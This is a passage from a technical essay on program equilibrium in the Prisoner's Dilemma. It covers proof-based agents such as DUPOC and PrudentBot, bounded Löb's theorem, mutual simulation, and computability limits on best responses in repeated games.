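- **PrudentBot** requires the same proof, and also a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot. For this extra proof it may use the additional axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but it defects against CooperateBot and so gets 3 where FairBot gets 2.

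These agents are idealised, because their actions depend on whether a proof of any length exists.

An algorithm can nevertheless compute how any two modal agents play each other. Barasz and colleagues contrast this with the earlier approach of van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, who looked for pairs of actions consistent with both programs' rules and sometimes found several or none. Because modal agents can mention actions only after a □, exactly one outcome is consistent with their rules.

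The algorithm works through levels numbered from 0. At each level, it treats a statement as provable if the statement holds at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every statement counts as provable there. The programs' actions stop changing after finitely many levels, and these final actions are the real outcome.

Consider FairBot against CUPOD without a budget, which cooperates unless Peano Arithmetic proves that its opponent defects:

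| Level | FairBot | CUPOD without a budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | D |
| 1 | D | C |
| 2 and above | D | C |

At level 0, both statements count as provable, so FairBot cooperates and CUPOD defects. At level 1, FairBot defects because CUPOD defected at level 0, and CUPOD cooperates because FairBot cooperated at level 0. Higher levels must also take level 0 into account, so the actions don't change after level 1. The outcome is the same as for DUPOC against CUPOD, but here it doesn't depend on how the proof system represents C and D.

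The algorithm predicts the match correctly, but FairBot still defects against an agent that cooperates with it, because Peano Arithmetic can't prove that this agent cooperates. In this language, anyone outside the game can compute the outcome, but the players' own tests still miss some agents that cooperate.

The restriction also excludes useful programs. Modal agents must treat two opponents alike if Peano Arithmetic proves that the two always behave alike, so CliqueBot isn't a modal agent.

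Researchers disagree about how much of this carries over to programs with a proof budget. Barasz and colleagues expected all their theorems to hold for such programs, given suitable budgets. Critch and colleagues were unsure whether existing results in logic are enough to build a budgeted version of every modal agent. Duclaux and colleagues have since built a budgeted version of PrudentBot, which uses the same budget for both of its searches. Whether two copies of it cooperate depends on the unsolved problem of how long a proof must be to show that another search finds nothing.

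## What does it cost to prove what an opponent will do?

A proof about an opponent must be no longer than the limit k, and a program needs time to find it. Even a short proof can take an enormous amount of time to find, because the program may have to search through a huge number of texts of the same length.

### How long the proof must be

CUPOD(10) cooperates with DefectBot because no proof that DefectBot defects fits within its limit of 10 symbols. Any such proof must contain the statement `DefectBot(CUPOD(10))==D`, which has 23 symbols even without spaces. CUPOD(10^9) defects because its limit is more than long enough for the full proof, which Critch and colleagues think a hardworking undergraduate could write out by hand.

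The statement includes the budget as part of CUPOD's name. Writing a number k in binary takes about lg k digits, where lg is the base-2 logarithm, so a billion takes 30 digits. A larger budget therefore makes the statement slightly longer, but it adds far more room for the proof than the extra digits take up.

DUPOC(k) cooperates with CooperateBot once k is large enough. Duclaux and colleagues argue that a single proof of fixed length shows that CooperateBot cooperates with DUPOC(k) for every k. Applying that proof to a particular k adds a number of symbols that grows only logarithmically with k, so the whole proof eventually fits within k symbols.

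### How long it takes to find

The alphabetical search is extremely slow. With 64 symbols, there are 64^100, or about 4 × 10^180, texts of length 100, and each further symbol multiplies the work by 64. A computer that had checked 10^18 texts a second since the Big Bang would have finished all texts of up to 19 symbols, but not those of 20. Critch and colleagues use the 100 characters that Python counts as printable, which gives 10^200 texts of length 100.

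Payoffs in a program game don't depend on how long the programs run, so the theorems about DUPOC and CUPOD hold however slow their proof searches are. The result about CUPOD(10^9) therefore describes what the program would return if it had unlimited time.

DUPOC(k)'s action depends on whether a proof of at most k symbols exists, not on the order of the search, so a better search can reach the same answer much sooner. Critch and colleagues point out that two copies of DUPOC would cooperate within a tiny fraction of a second if the search happened to try the right proof first. Checking a proof is fast because, in realistic proof systems, the time grows only in proportion to the proof's length. Existing proof software also uses heuristics, or rules of thumb about which steps to try next, instead of going through texts alphabetically. But the more freely players can write their programs, the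 less a search can rely on proofs prepared in advance.

Searching in a clever order helps only if a proof exists. Against DefectBot, no proof of cooperation exists, so DUPOC(k) must rule out every candidate proof before it returns D. It could save time by also looking for a proof of defection. If it finds one, it can defect at once, because a sound system can't also prove cooperation. If it finds neither proof, it has to keep searching or give up early, which has the same drawback as a lower search limit.

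Critch and colleagues pose as an open problem whether two copies of DUPOC, written with heuristic search in an existing proof language such as HOL or Coq, can finish and cooperate on an ordinary retail computer. They conjecture that this can be done, and ask how much the two implementations could differ before it stopped working. Duclaux and colleagues address four of that paper's ten open problems, but not this one. They consider completing the search impractical, so they prove what the programs would do instead of running them, and neither paper reports a working run.

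### Why two copies of DUPOC cooperate

When DUPOC(k) plays a copy of itself, both copies cooperate if k is large, even though each cooperates only if it first finds a proof that DUPOC(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k). The search seems to lead to an infinite regress, in which the first program must prove that the second finds a proof that the first finds a proof, and so on, and no such proof would fit within k symbols. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, around 95% predicted that the search would fail and the program would defect.

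This follows from a bounded version of Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a proof system can prove "if p has a proof, then p is true" for some statement p. Löb's theorem is that the system can then prove p itself. Critch extended this to proofs of limited length. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, let f be a computable function, and suppose that the system proves:

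```
For every k: if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k) is true.
```

Then, provided that f grows fast enough, the system also proves that p(k) is true for every k above some threshold.

How fast f must grow depends on how many symbols the system needs to verify its own proofs. Let E(n) be a length that always suffices to prove, inside the system, that a statement has a proof of n symbols. For every constant c, f(k) must eventually exceed every constant multiple of E(c · lg k). If E(n) is proportional to n, f(k) must eventually exceed every constant multiple of lg k. The function f(k) = k does so, since even a million times lg k is smaller than k once k is large.

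To apply the theorem to DUPOC, let p(k) be "DUPOC(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k)" and let f(k) be k. The system can prove from DUPOC's code that if p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, the search finds it and DUPOC(k) cooperates. This is the premise the theorem requires, and proving it does not require determining whether p(k) has such a proof. Two copies of DUPOC(k) therefore cooperate for every k above some threshold.

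The proof of the theorem avoids the regress by using a sentence that refers to itself, much as a program can refer to its own text. For DUPOC, the sentence is:

```
L: If L has a short proof, the two copies of DUPOC(k) cooperate.
```

"Short" here means a length well above lg k but well below k, such as the square root of k · lg k when E(n) is proportional to n. The argument then has four steps:

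1. Suppose L has a short proof. The system can then prove that L has one. Together with L, this gives a proof that the copies cooperate, and for large k the whole proof takes fewer than k symbols.
2. Both copies would find this proof and cooperate.
3. So if L has a short proof, the copies cooperate. But this is L itself, so steps 1 and 2 have proved L.
4. This proof of L covers all large k at once. For a particular k, it takes a fixed number of symbols plus a few multiples of lg k, which is short when k is large. By step 3, the copies cooperate.

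The argument uses only the fact that a proof of cooperation makes the programs cooperate if it fits within the budget, so it never has to follow one program's search inside the other's.

The same argument, with defection in place of cooperation, shows that two copies of CUPOD(k) defect when k is large. When the budget is too small for any proof, their searches fail and they cooperate. Two CUPODs therefore each score 2 points less with a very large budget than with a very small one, while two DUPOCs each score 2 points more.

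Critch proves that two programs, even if they aren't copies and have unequal budgets, cooperate at large budgets if each one cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other does. Each program's search must also allow extra symbols when its opponent's text is longer. If E(n) is proportional to n, this allowance has to grow faster than any constant multiple of the text's length.

None of these results gives the threshold. Critch and colleagues ask for a version of the theorem that tracks proof lengths, so that software could report the budget each match requires. They also assume that E(n) is proportional to n. Duclaux and colleagues avoid this assumption by proving that E(n) in their system grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16. That bound is enough for DUPOC, because (lg k)^16 stays below k once k passes about 3 × 10^32. The true threshold may be far lower, because the polynomial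 is only an upper bound on E(n).

Bounded Löb's theorem can also produce unexpected results when a program plays an opponent that isn't a copy of itself. DIMCID(k) defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. Critch and colleagues gave its match with CooperateBot as an easy example and concluded that both cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues show that DIMCID(k) defects against every program when k is large enough. A proof that DIMCID(k) defects would also prove the statement it searches for, because an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true in logic. Such a proof would therefore make it defect, and by the bounded theorem the proof exists, whatever the opponent does.

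### When a proof of failure exceeds the budget

After a successful search, the proof it found is evidence of the success. A failed search leaves no such evidence. One can always prove that it failed by listing every text of up to k symbols and checking that none is a proof of the statement, but this takes far more than k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues show that shorter methods can't always bring the length down to k. Their example is a program that contradicts its own search:

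```
AntiBot(k)(opponent):
    if proof_search(k, "AntiBot(k)(AntiBot(k)) == D"):
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

Suppose AntiBot(k) plays itself and finds a proof that its opponent defects. It then returns C. But the proof system is sound, so it must also return D, which is impossible. The search therefore fails, and AntiBot(k) returns D. This means that AntiBot(k) does defect against itself, but no proof of that fact has k symbols or fewer. A proof that the search fails could be extended in a few steps to prove that AntiBot(k) defects, so it can't be much shorter than k symbols and may be longer.

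The same difficulty arises with programs that don't contradict themselves. CupodTrollBot cooperates with everyone except CUPOD(k), provided that k is large enough for it to recognise CUPOD(k):

```
CupodTrollBot(k)(opponent):
    if proof_search(k, "opponent is the program CUPOD(k)"):
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

This search fails against DUPOC(k) at every budget because DUPOC(k) is a different program, so the troll cooperates. DUPOC(k) would also cooperate if it could prove within k symbols that the troll cooperates. But the troll cooperates only because its own search found nothing, so DUPOC(k) needs a proof of at most k symbols that a search with the same budget k fails. It is not known whether such a proof exists. If it does, both players get 2. Otherwise DUPOC(k) defects and gets 3, and the troll gets −1.

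The troll could compare the two texts directly instead of searching for a proof about them. It would still treat each opponent as before, but DUPOC(k) could prove the troll's cooperation for large k by following the comparison step by step.

PrudentBot has the same problem when it needs a proof that DUPOC(k) defects against DefectBot, since DUPOC(k) defects only because its search fails. The bounded PrudentBot lacks the extra axiom that lets the unbounded version prove this. A program with a far larger budget than its opponent's could prove the failure by listing every text the opponent searches, but two players can't both have the larger budget.

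### The bounded consistency problem

Duclaux and colleagues connect these matches to an open question in logic. Let Con(n) be the statement that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. The system can prove Con(n) for any particular n, since there are only finitely many proofs to check. The open question is how long the shortest proof of Con(n) must be.

Harvey Friedman (in unpublished work from 1979) and Pavel Pudlák (in 1986) showed that the proof needs at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε greater than 0. This bound leaves a wide range of possible lengths. If ε were 1/2, for example, the proof for n = 10^12 would need at least a million symbols. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, it is still an open question whether about n symbols are enough.

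The link to the troll is that anything follows from a contradiction. If the system could prove a contradiction in slightly fewer than k symbols, a few more lines would turn that proof into a proof that DUPOC(k) is the program CUPOD(k), and the troll's search would succeed. So a proof that this search fails is nearly a proof that no such contradiction exists.

Duclaux and colleagues show that if DUPOC(k) can prove within k symbols that the troll cooperates, then for large k the system can prove Con(n), with n just below k, in just over k symbols. The differences grow only like log k and (log k)^2. If someone showed that proving Con(n) takes at least 2n symbols for all large n, DUPOC(k) would have to defect against the troll for large k.

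### What the Lean formalisation leaves open

Duclaux and colleagues wrote their theory in Lean, in about 159,000 lines with some 11,000 theorems and lemmas. Language-model agents wrote most of the code over about two months, while the researchers designed the definitions and the statements to prove. Lean's kernel checks the proof of every theorem, so readers don't have to trust the agents, but they still have to judge whether the definitions describe the intended game. All the results depend on ten definitions, including those of a proof's length and of what a program plays. About 96,000 of the lines prove that the system can check its own proofs using proofs of limited length, which the bounded version of Löb's theorem requires.

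The main set of twelve programs gives 78 pairings, including each program against itself. The formalisation settles 69 of them, some at every budget and others only above a threshold that nobody has computed. The other nine depend on whether a program can prove, within its budget, that some search fails, and Lean has checked what happens in either case. All nine involve DUPOC or CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's.

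One of the nine is DUPOC against DBot, a program that runs its opponent against DefectBot and returns the opposite action. DUPOC(k) defects against DefectBot, so DBot cooperates with DUPOC(k). To cooperate in return, DUPOC(k) would have to prove within k symbols that its own search fails against DefectBot. The table gives this match and three others, two of them from a separate set of results for PrudentBot, with the first program's action first:

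| Match at large budgets | If no proof of the failure fits | If one fits |
|---|---|---|
| DUPOC against CupodTrollBot | D, C | C, C |
| DUPOC against DBot | D, C | C, C |
| PrudentBot against DUPOC | D, D | C, C |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | D, D | C, C |

The match between CUPOD and CIMCIC depends on two such questions. If CIMCIC can prove within its budget that its cooperation implies CUPOD's, both cooperate. If it can't, but CUPOD can prove that CIMCIC defects, both defect. If neither finds a proof, CUPOD cooperates and CIMCIC defects. Critch and colleagues had already narrowed the match to these three outcomes, and determining which one occurs is at least as hard as the bounded consistency problem.

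## What does it cost to simulate an opponent?

A player that finds no proof about its opponent can run the opponent's program instead. This requires no search, because each step determines the next. But to learn what an opponent returns after a billion steps, the player has to carry out all billion, with some extra work for each.

Simulating an opponent takes more work than running it directly because the simulator has to interpret the opponent's code. For each step, it looks up the next instruction, works out its effect and updates a record of the opponent's memory. The examples below assume that each simulated step takes 100 real ones, though the true factor depends on the machine. Among Turing machines with several tapes, one universal machine can simulate t steps of any other in about t · lg t steps, times a constant that depends on the simulated program.

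### Halting within a time limit

The *bounded halting problem* asks whether a program p halts on an input x within T steps. Unlike the halting problem, it is decidable, since one can run p for T steps and look. Some programs allow a shortcut, but no method is much faster than running on every program. To see this, let `halts_within(p, x, T)` always answer correctly, and write this program for some fixed T:

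```
HurriedSpoiler(x):
    if halts_within(my_source, x, T):
        loop forever
    else:
        return
```

As with Spoiler, returning True would be wrong, so the call must return False, and HurriedSpoiler then stops at once. But False is correct only if HurriedSpoiler runs for more than T steps. All but a small number c of those steps happen inside the call, so `halts_within` needs more than T − c steps to answer.

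A time limit of 10^9 takes ten digits to write, and each further digit multiplies the worst-case work by ten. The time needed thus grows exponentially with the length of the question. This is a theorem, although similar claims about many famous problems are only conjectures.

### More time answers more questions

The *time hierarchy theorem*, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns first proved in 1965, states that programs with more time can answer more questions. Let f(n) and g(n) be two time limits for inputs of length n, both simple enough for a machine to keep track of. If g(n) grows faster than f(n) · lg f(n), then there is a yes-or-no question that some program can answer within g(n) steps but no program can answer within f(n) steps. For example, some questions can be answered within n³ steps but not within n² steps. The proof uses a machine that reads a program's text, runs the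 program on that text for as long as g allows, and returns the opposite answer. The factor lg f(n) accounts for the extra steps needed to simulate the program rather than run it directly.

The theorem is about inputs of growing length, but a program game needs a version for one fixed time limit. Suppose `predict(q, m)` always returns C or D within T steps. The contrarian program calls `predict` on itself and returns the opposite action. This takes at most T + c steps, where c covers writing out its own text and reversing the answer. So no predictor limited to T steps is right about all programs that halt within T + c steps. The contrarian contains the predictor's code, so c grows with the length of that code, but c is small compared with T if the code is short.

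This limit applies to every method of prediction, including proof search. Unlike the limits that come from undecidability, it can be overcome with more computation. A predictor with slightly more than 100T steps can run any program that halts within T steps and so predict it correctly.

### A million steps against a billion

Suppose the rules allow Row's program 10^6 steps and Column's program 10^9, and neither program randomises. Simulating Row's program to the end takes Column at most 10^8 steps. Column can therefore always find out what Row will do, and it has at least 9 × 10^8 steps left to do the opposite.

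Row can't do the same to Column. Row has 10^6 steps, which is enough to simulate only the first 10^4 steps of Column's program, and that program may run for 10^9. Row may be able to prove what some of Column's possible programs do, but no forecasting method works for all of them, because Column's program can run Row's method and then choose a different action from the one it predicts. Row also can't guarantee that its action will differ from Column's, because Column might submit a program that runs Row's program and returns the same action.

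In the Prisoner's Dilemma, contradicting an opponent is a poor use of the larger budget. Column does better with the program that copies:

```
Copycat(opponent):
    return opponent(my_source)
```

Against opponents limited to 10^6 steps, simulation is a sound and complete test for cooperation, though no test is both against all programs. Row lacks the compute to run Copycat in general, but it can recognise the text. Suppose Row cooperates if Column's text is exactly Copycat and defects otherwise. Both programs then halt and cooperate. If Column submits anything else, Row defects and Column gets at most 0. If Row submits anything else, Copycat still matches Row's action, so Row gets 2 or 0. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium. Row needs only a quick comparison of texts to reach it, but cooperation again depends on every character of Column's program.

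### When two programs run each other

Two Copycats never return an action, because each runs the other, which runs the first, and so on. In *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld points out that Copycat would work if one player submitted it first and the other then replied. The second player would get 2 by submitting a program that cooperates. The regress appears when both players submit at the same time and choose to simulate.

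More computing power hardly helps with nested simulation, because the slowdown multiplies at each level if each program contains its own simulator. Simulating one step takes 100 steps at the first level of nesting, 10^4 at the second and 10^8 at the fourth, so a program limited to 10^9 steps can simulate only ten steps at the fourth level. A language with a built-in command for running other programs avoids this multiplication, but two Copycats still never finish simulating each other.

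A program can avoid an infinite regress of simulations by running its opponent for at most N steps and taking a default action if the opponent hasn't finished. Two copies of such a program always take the default, because simulating its twin to the end would take a copy more steps than the twin takes, and identical programs take the same number of steps. If the default is to defect (D), both copies defect and get 0 each. If it is to cooperate (C), they both cooperate, but the program may also cooperate with opponents that take more than N steps to defect.

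Time limits also lead programmers to use faster tests. Filan took part in a tournament on the prediction-market site Manifold whose rules disqualified programs that ran too long. Many entrants checked the opponent's program for a piece of text that promised cooperation. Oesterheld recalls an earlier tournament where he thinks the winning program contained the text that others looked for but defected anyway.

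Another escape limits the depth of nesting. Oesterheld describes a hierarchy of programs to Filan, which one can write like this:

```
Level(0)(opponent):
    return C

Level(n)(opponent):
    return opponent(Level(n-1))
```

Two copies of Level(n) reach Level(0) after 2n nested runs, and both cooperate. But Level(n) runs its opponent against Level(n−1), which is a different program. An opponent that defects only against the exact text of Level(n) gets 3, and Level(n) gets −1.

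Oesterheld's remedy is for the player to choose n at random when submitting the program. An opponent that meets Level(n) then can't determine whether it is in the real match or in a simulation run by Level(n+1). Defecting against Level(n) gains one point if the player drew n and loses three if the player drew n+1, so it has no expected gain as long as each level is at least a third as likely as the one below it.

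*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) puts the randomness inside the program, which cooperates immediately with a small probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the opponent's action. When two such programs play each other, they halt with probability 1, after about 1/ε runs on average, and both cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives 2/3 as the largest ε for which they are in equilibrium. Its payoffs are each one point higher than those used here, which does not change how any of them compare.

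The average of 1/ε holds only if runs take the same time at every depth. If each level is 100 times slower than the one above, the average time is infinite unless ε exceeds 0.99, because each further level takes 100 times as long and, for small ε, is only slightly less likely. A player who wants both an equilibrium and a finite average time therefore needs a language with a built-in command for running programs.

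The table compares the escapes against opponents that don't randomise:

| Escape | Score against a copy | Worst score against any opponent that halts | Halts if the opponent never does? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit, default D | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Time limit, default C | 2 | −1 | Yes |
| Nesting limit n, above 0 | 2 | −1 | No |
| Stopping at random | 2 | −ε on average | Only with probability ε |

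With three or more players, stopping at random isn't enough to guarantee that the programs halt. A program that runs two opponents starts two runs, and each of these starts two more with probability 1 − ε, which Cooper and colleagues call a "hydra of simulations". Their programs first draw a number of levels, then adjust the random numbers they pass to the simulated programs so that those draw fewer levels. This makes the programs halt with probability 1. The average running time is still infinite if at least two of the programs use an ε below 1/2, because the number of runs multiplies at each level. But most of these runs are duplicates, and a program that stores and reuses their results has a finite average running time that grows only polynomially with 1/ε.

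### What a run shows and what a proof shows

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs, while a run shows only what a program returns on one. For example, a few lines suffice to prove that CooperateBot cooperates with every opponent, which no number of runs could establish. A proof can also be much shorter than the run it describes, as with the program that counts to a trillion before it cooperates. Because of the bounded version of Löb's theorem, two copies of DUPOC can finish their match, whereas two Copycats run forever.

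A finished run already counts as a proof, but nobody knows whether much shorter proofs always exist. Suppose that every true statement about what a program does within T steps had a proof whose length grew only polynomially with the number of digits in T. Then EXP, the class of yes-or-no questions that programs can answer in exponential time, would equal NP, the class whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a program can check quickly. Most complexity theorists doubt that the two are equal, but nobody has ruled it out. The contrarian argument therefore limits how fast a predictor can work but leaves open how short the proofs might be.

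Running the opponent's program has the advantage that the player doesn't have to understand its code. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a large neural network. Anyone with the network can compute its output, but it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about that output. Oesterheld likes the proof-based programs but asks Filan which programs one can prove things about in practice. Filan replies that he sees proof-based programs as a model of agents with good beliefs about each other, whether or not those beliefs come from exact proofs.

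Some software works between the two methods. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy*, a post about programs that condition on each other's output, points to *symbolic execution*, which follows a program's possible paths using symbols instead of specific inputs. One pass along a path then covers every input that leads down it. Mayhem, which won a 2016 automated hacking and defence contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, uses this technique on compiled programs without their source code. The method can still take a lot of computation, because each branch in a program can double the number of paths.

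### The dispute over which is cheaper

Critch and colleagues report that Oesterheld considers mutual simulation more efficient than proving things about the opponent's code, because blind proof search is slow. They respond that proof search can be more efficient than simulation if it first tries hypotheses that would end the loop of two programs reasoning about each other.

Filan raised a similar objection with Oesterheld in 2026. Once a program has the proof that two copies cooperate, it does the same amount of work every time, whereas the simulating programs go back and forth for longer as ε shrinks. Oesterheld agreed that this is wasteful. He suggested running the opponent through a compiler, software that translates programs and can simplify them. The compiler could detect that two copies only pass an action back and forth until one of them stops. It could then draw the number of levels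 directly, or even determine that the action must be C and skip the runs. Filan remarked that such a compiler is checking for some proofs. Oesterheld agreed, but said it would look only for a few specific kinds and would not need a general proof search.

The two sides are comparing different cases. Critch and colleagues' fast search relies on the right proof coming early in the search, and Oesterheld's compiler relies on recognising a familiar kind of opponent. If an unfamiliar program halts quickly, running it is safer, since the player knows how to proceed without finding a proof. Simulation is also further along in practice, since Oesterheld has published his program in a dialect of Lisp, whereas a practical DUPOC remains an open problem.

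Two programs can cooperate even if they use different methods to predict each other. Oesterheld (2022) proves that his random-stopping program and a version of DUPOC with no limit on proof length cooperate with each other. DUPOC can prove from the other program's code that the program will cooperate if DUPOC does, and by Löb's theorem it can then prove that the program will cooperate. If DUPOC's proof length were limited, the simulating program would still need a lot of computation unless it stopped immediately, because it would have to run DUPOC's whole proof search.

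## Can a program always compute its best response?

A player that can predict its opponent still has to decide what to submit against it. A *best response* to an opponent is a strategy that earns at least as much against that opponent as any other strategy would. Three things can go wrong when a player looks for one:

- No best response may exist.
- One may exist, but no program plays it.
- A program may play it, but no single algorithm finds such a program for every opponent.

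In a one-shot program game, only the last of these can happen if the opponent always halts. Row's score against a given opponent can only be 3, 2, 0 or −1, so some program earns the highest possible score. But no algorithm can find such a program for every opponent. We can show this with LateCooperator, which is the earlier program Patient with its two actions swapped. It runs some program P on an input x for one step per character of its opponent's text, then cooperates if P has halted and defects otherwise.

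If P never halts, LateCooperator defects against everyone, and a best response earns 0. If P halts after t steps, LateCooperator cooperates with every program of at least t characters, so a best response is a defecting program at least that long, which earns 3. If an algorithm could always find a best response, running LateCooperator on the text of the program it found would return C if P halts and D if it doesn't, which would solve the halting problem. A player can therefore predict how LateCooperator will treat any particular program, but can't always tell whether some longer program would do better.

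### Rational players as machines

Economists came to these limits by asking what "rational" means. In *Modeling Rational Players*, Binmore (1987) could easily name at least ten rival definitions of equilibrium for games in which a move can give other players information. He proposed describing a player's reasoning explicitly as a machine's computation, so that a theory couldn't assume players reach conclusions that no procedure can reach. Under this approach, the limits of computability apply to rational players.

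Anderlini (1990), in *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games*, considered Turing machines that receive all the relevant information about a game and then play it once. He proved that no Turing machine always plays correctly given its opponent's choice. Matching Pennies illustrates this better than the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is the better action whatever the opponent does. In Matching Pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and Row wins a point from Column if the coins match and loses one if they differ. If Row's program always halts, Column can beat it with a program that runs Row's program and shows the other side.

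Limiting a player to rational opponents does not remove the problem, because Anderlini's result also holds when all the machines are economic optimisers. The contrarian is an optimiser in Matching Pennies, since Column wins by differing from Row. Anderlini attributes the difficulty to the fact that no machine can always decide whether another player is rational.

*Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium* (Canning, 1992) considers two players who each use an algorithm, where both algorithms are common knowledge. It shows that the players can act rationally if they face only a certain natural class of solvable games and only opponents whose algorithms are themselves rational. The outcome is then a Nash equilibrium. Rational play is also possible on many other combinations of games and opponents, but each combination needs its own algorithm, and no algorithm is rational on all of them.

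In a simple example, two players both want to choose the same side of the road. A program that runs its opponent and chooses the same side is a best response to every program that picks a side without running its opponent, but if it plays a copy of itself, both run forever. A program that always chooses left succeeds against its own copy but fails against one that always chooses right. A designer could combine the two by first checking the opponent's text against a list of known programs, but the combined program would still fail against some opponents.

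### Payoffs that a program can only approximate

Choosing the better of two actions can be impossible for a program even without an opponent to predict. *The rationality/computability trade-off in finite games* (Prasad, 2009) allows payoffs to be any computable numbers, meaning numbers that a program can approximate to any desired precision. Every finite game with such payoffs has an equilibrium with computable strategies, but no single algorithm can compute an equilibrium for every such game. Best-response functions can be uncomputable even in games whose equilibria are computable.

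Near-ties explain how this can happen. Let action A pay 0 and action B pay an amount b that depends on some program P:

```
b =  2^(−t)   if P halts after t steps with the answer "yes"
b = −2^(−t)   if P halts after t steps with the answer "no"
b =  0        if P never halts
```

A program can approximate b to any accuracy by running P for long enough. But an algorithm that always chose a best action would choose B whenever P outputs "yes" and A whenever P outputs "no", so it would solve the Consistent Guessing Problem, which no program can do.

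A player who accepts a loss of up to 0.001 avoids the problem. The player runs P for ten steps, and if P hasn't halted by then, the two actions' payoffs differ by less than 0.001, so the player can choose either. Prasad proves more generally that approximate equilibria and error-prone responses are computable. The problem also disappears when the payoffs are whole numbers written out in a table, because a program can then check whether two of them are equal.

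### When waiting always pays

Repeated games produce worse failures, even with whole-number payoffs. The players repeat the same game forever and see all earlier moves. A strategy gives the next action for each possible history, and it is computable if some program that always halts computes that action. A player who has such a program for an opponent's strategy can therefore predict the opponent's next move after any history.

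The simplest way to score an infinite game is by the long-run average payoff per round. If the average never settles, the score is the lowest level it keeps returning to. The payoffs in any finite number of rounds don't affect the score.

Knoblauch (1994), in *Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, constructed two computable strategies for this game. Fortnow and Whang (1994) report in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* that one has no best response, and the other has a best response but no computable one.

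Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, give a short example of a strategy with no best response. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it has Column defect for as long as Row has only cooperated. If Row first defects in round t, Column cooperates from then on, except in rounds whose number is a multiple of t + 1. Row's best continuation is to defect in every round, which earns 3 in t out of every t + 1 rounds and 0 in the other:

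| Row first defects in round | Row's long-run average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 2.7 |
| 99 | 2.97 |
| Never | −1 |

Waiting one more round always raises the average, and the rounds spent waiting don't lower it in the long run. But waiting forever is the worst choice, so no strategy is best. A simple program can still bring the average as close to 3 as Row likes.

### An opponent with no computable best response

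Dargaj and Simonsen also build computable strategies that have best responses, but none that a program can compute. They start with an ordinary equilibrium of the repeated game and add a few rounds in which Row's moves count as answers to questions about programs.

For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the ordinary equilibrium can be one in which both players cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever. Number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. Rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and every later power of two are test rounds. In round 2^t, Row's action counts as a forecast of what program t returns when it reads its own number. Cooperating means "0", and defecting means "something else". Column then plays as follows:

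```
Examiner(history of the first T rounds):
    for each t with 2^t at most T:
        run program t on the number t for up to T − t steps
        if it returned 0 and Row defected in round 2^t:
            return D
        if it returned something else and Row cooperated in round 2^t:
            return D
    if Row has defected in any round that was not a test round:
        return D
    return C
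```

Examiner always halts because it runs finitely many programs, each for a limited number of steps. If program t halts on its own number, Examiner eventually detects this and, if the forecast was wrong, defects in every later round. If t never halts on that input, Examiner accepts either forecast.

If Row makes no wrong forecasts and cooperates in all the other rounds, Examiner always cooperates. Only 19 of the first million rounds are test rounds, and their share keeps shrinking, so Row's long-run average is 2 whatever the tests require. Any other behaviour eventually makes Examiner defect forever, and Row's average is then at most 0. Forecasting correctly is therefore a best response.

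No program plays it. If a program p did, anyone could guess what program t returns on its own number by running p against Examiner for 2^t rounds and looking at p's last action. This procedure would always halt, and its guess would be right whenever t halts on its own number, so it would solve another version of the Consistent Guessing Problem.

No program can even approximate the best response here, because every program eventually makes a wrong forecast or defects in an ordinary round. Every program therefore averages at most 0, while the best response averages 2. Column loses nothing by playing this way. If Row forecasts correctly and punishes any departure by Column, both players get 2 and the two strategies are in equilibrium. Nobody had shown such an equilibrium for Knoblauch's strategy.

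However, the wrong forecast may come extremely late. A designer can build the first thousand correct answers into Row's program, which will then avoid punishment until at least round 2^1001. If programs are numbered in order of length, a typical 100-character program has a number around 10^240, so the question about it comes up in round 2^(10^240). The theorem depends on a score that ignores everything before that round.

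### Which games allow this

Examiner can enforce its tests because Column can reduce Row's payoff by defecting. Dargaj and Simonsen prove that some power of this kind is sufficient for the construction. They call a game trivial for Row if Row can get its highest possible payoff whatever Column does. Rock-paper-scissors is trivial because Row has a winning reply to each of Column's actions. In a trivial game, Row can run Column's program to get Column's next move and play the best reply, and no strategy does better.

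In every other two-player game, Column has a computable strategy with no best response, and also one with a best response that no program plays. The Prisoner's Dilemma is one of these games, because Row can get 3 against a cooperator but only 0 against a defector. One pass through the payoff table is enough to tell whether a game is trivial.

The condition is stricter if Column's strategy must also be part of an equilibrium. Row must then have at least two actions, and some equilibrium of the repeated game must give Row more than it would get under Column's harshest punishment. Stag hunt meets this condition because Row can secure 1 by hunting hare alone, and always hunting stag together is an equilibrium that gives each player 3. Deadlock doesn't meet it because Row can secure 2 and no equilibrium gives Row more. Every equilibrium strategy that a program can play as Column in Deadlock therefore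 has a computable best response.

The characterisation covers players who don't randomise and who care only about long-run averages. Dargaj and Simonsen leave open the case of randomised strategies and a full characterisation for players who value early rounds more than later ones.

### Predicting is easier than optimising

Fortnow and Whang compare the Prisoner's Dilemma with Matching Pennies to separate predicting an opponent's moves from computing a best response. In Matching Pennies, Row can win every round if it predicts every move, and Column cannot reward or punish Row's earlier moves. One program eventually wins every round against any opponent that runs in polynomial time. It goes through a list of all such opponents, assumes it faces the first, and moves on to the next whenever it loses a round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the move that earns most now can make Row lose all its later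 payoffs, so Row's best response depends on how Column's program would respond to every possible future.

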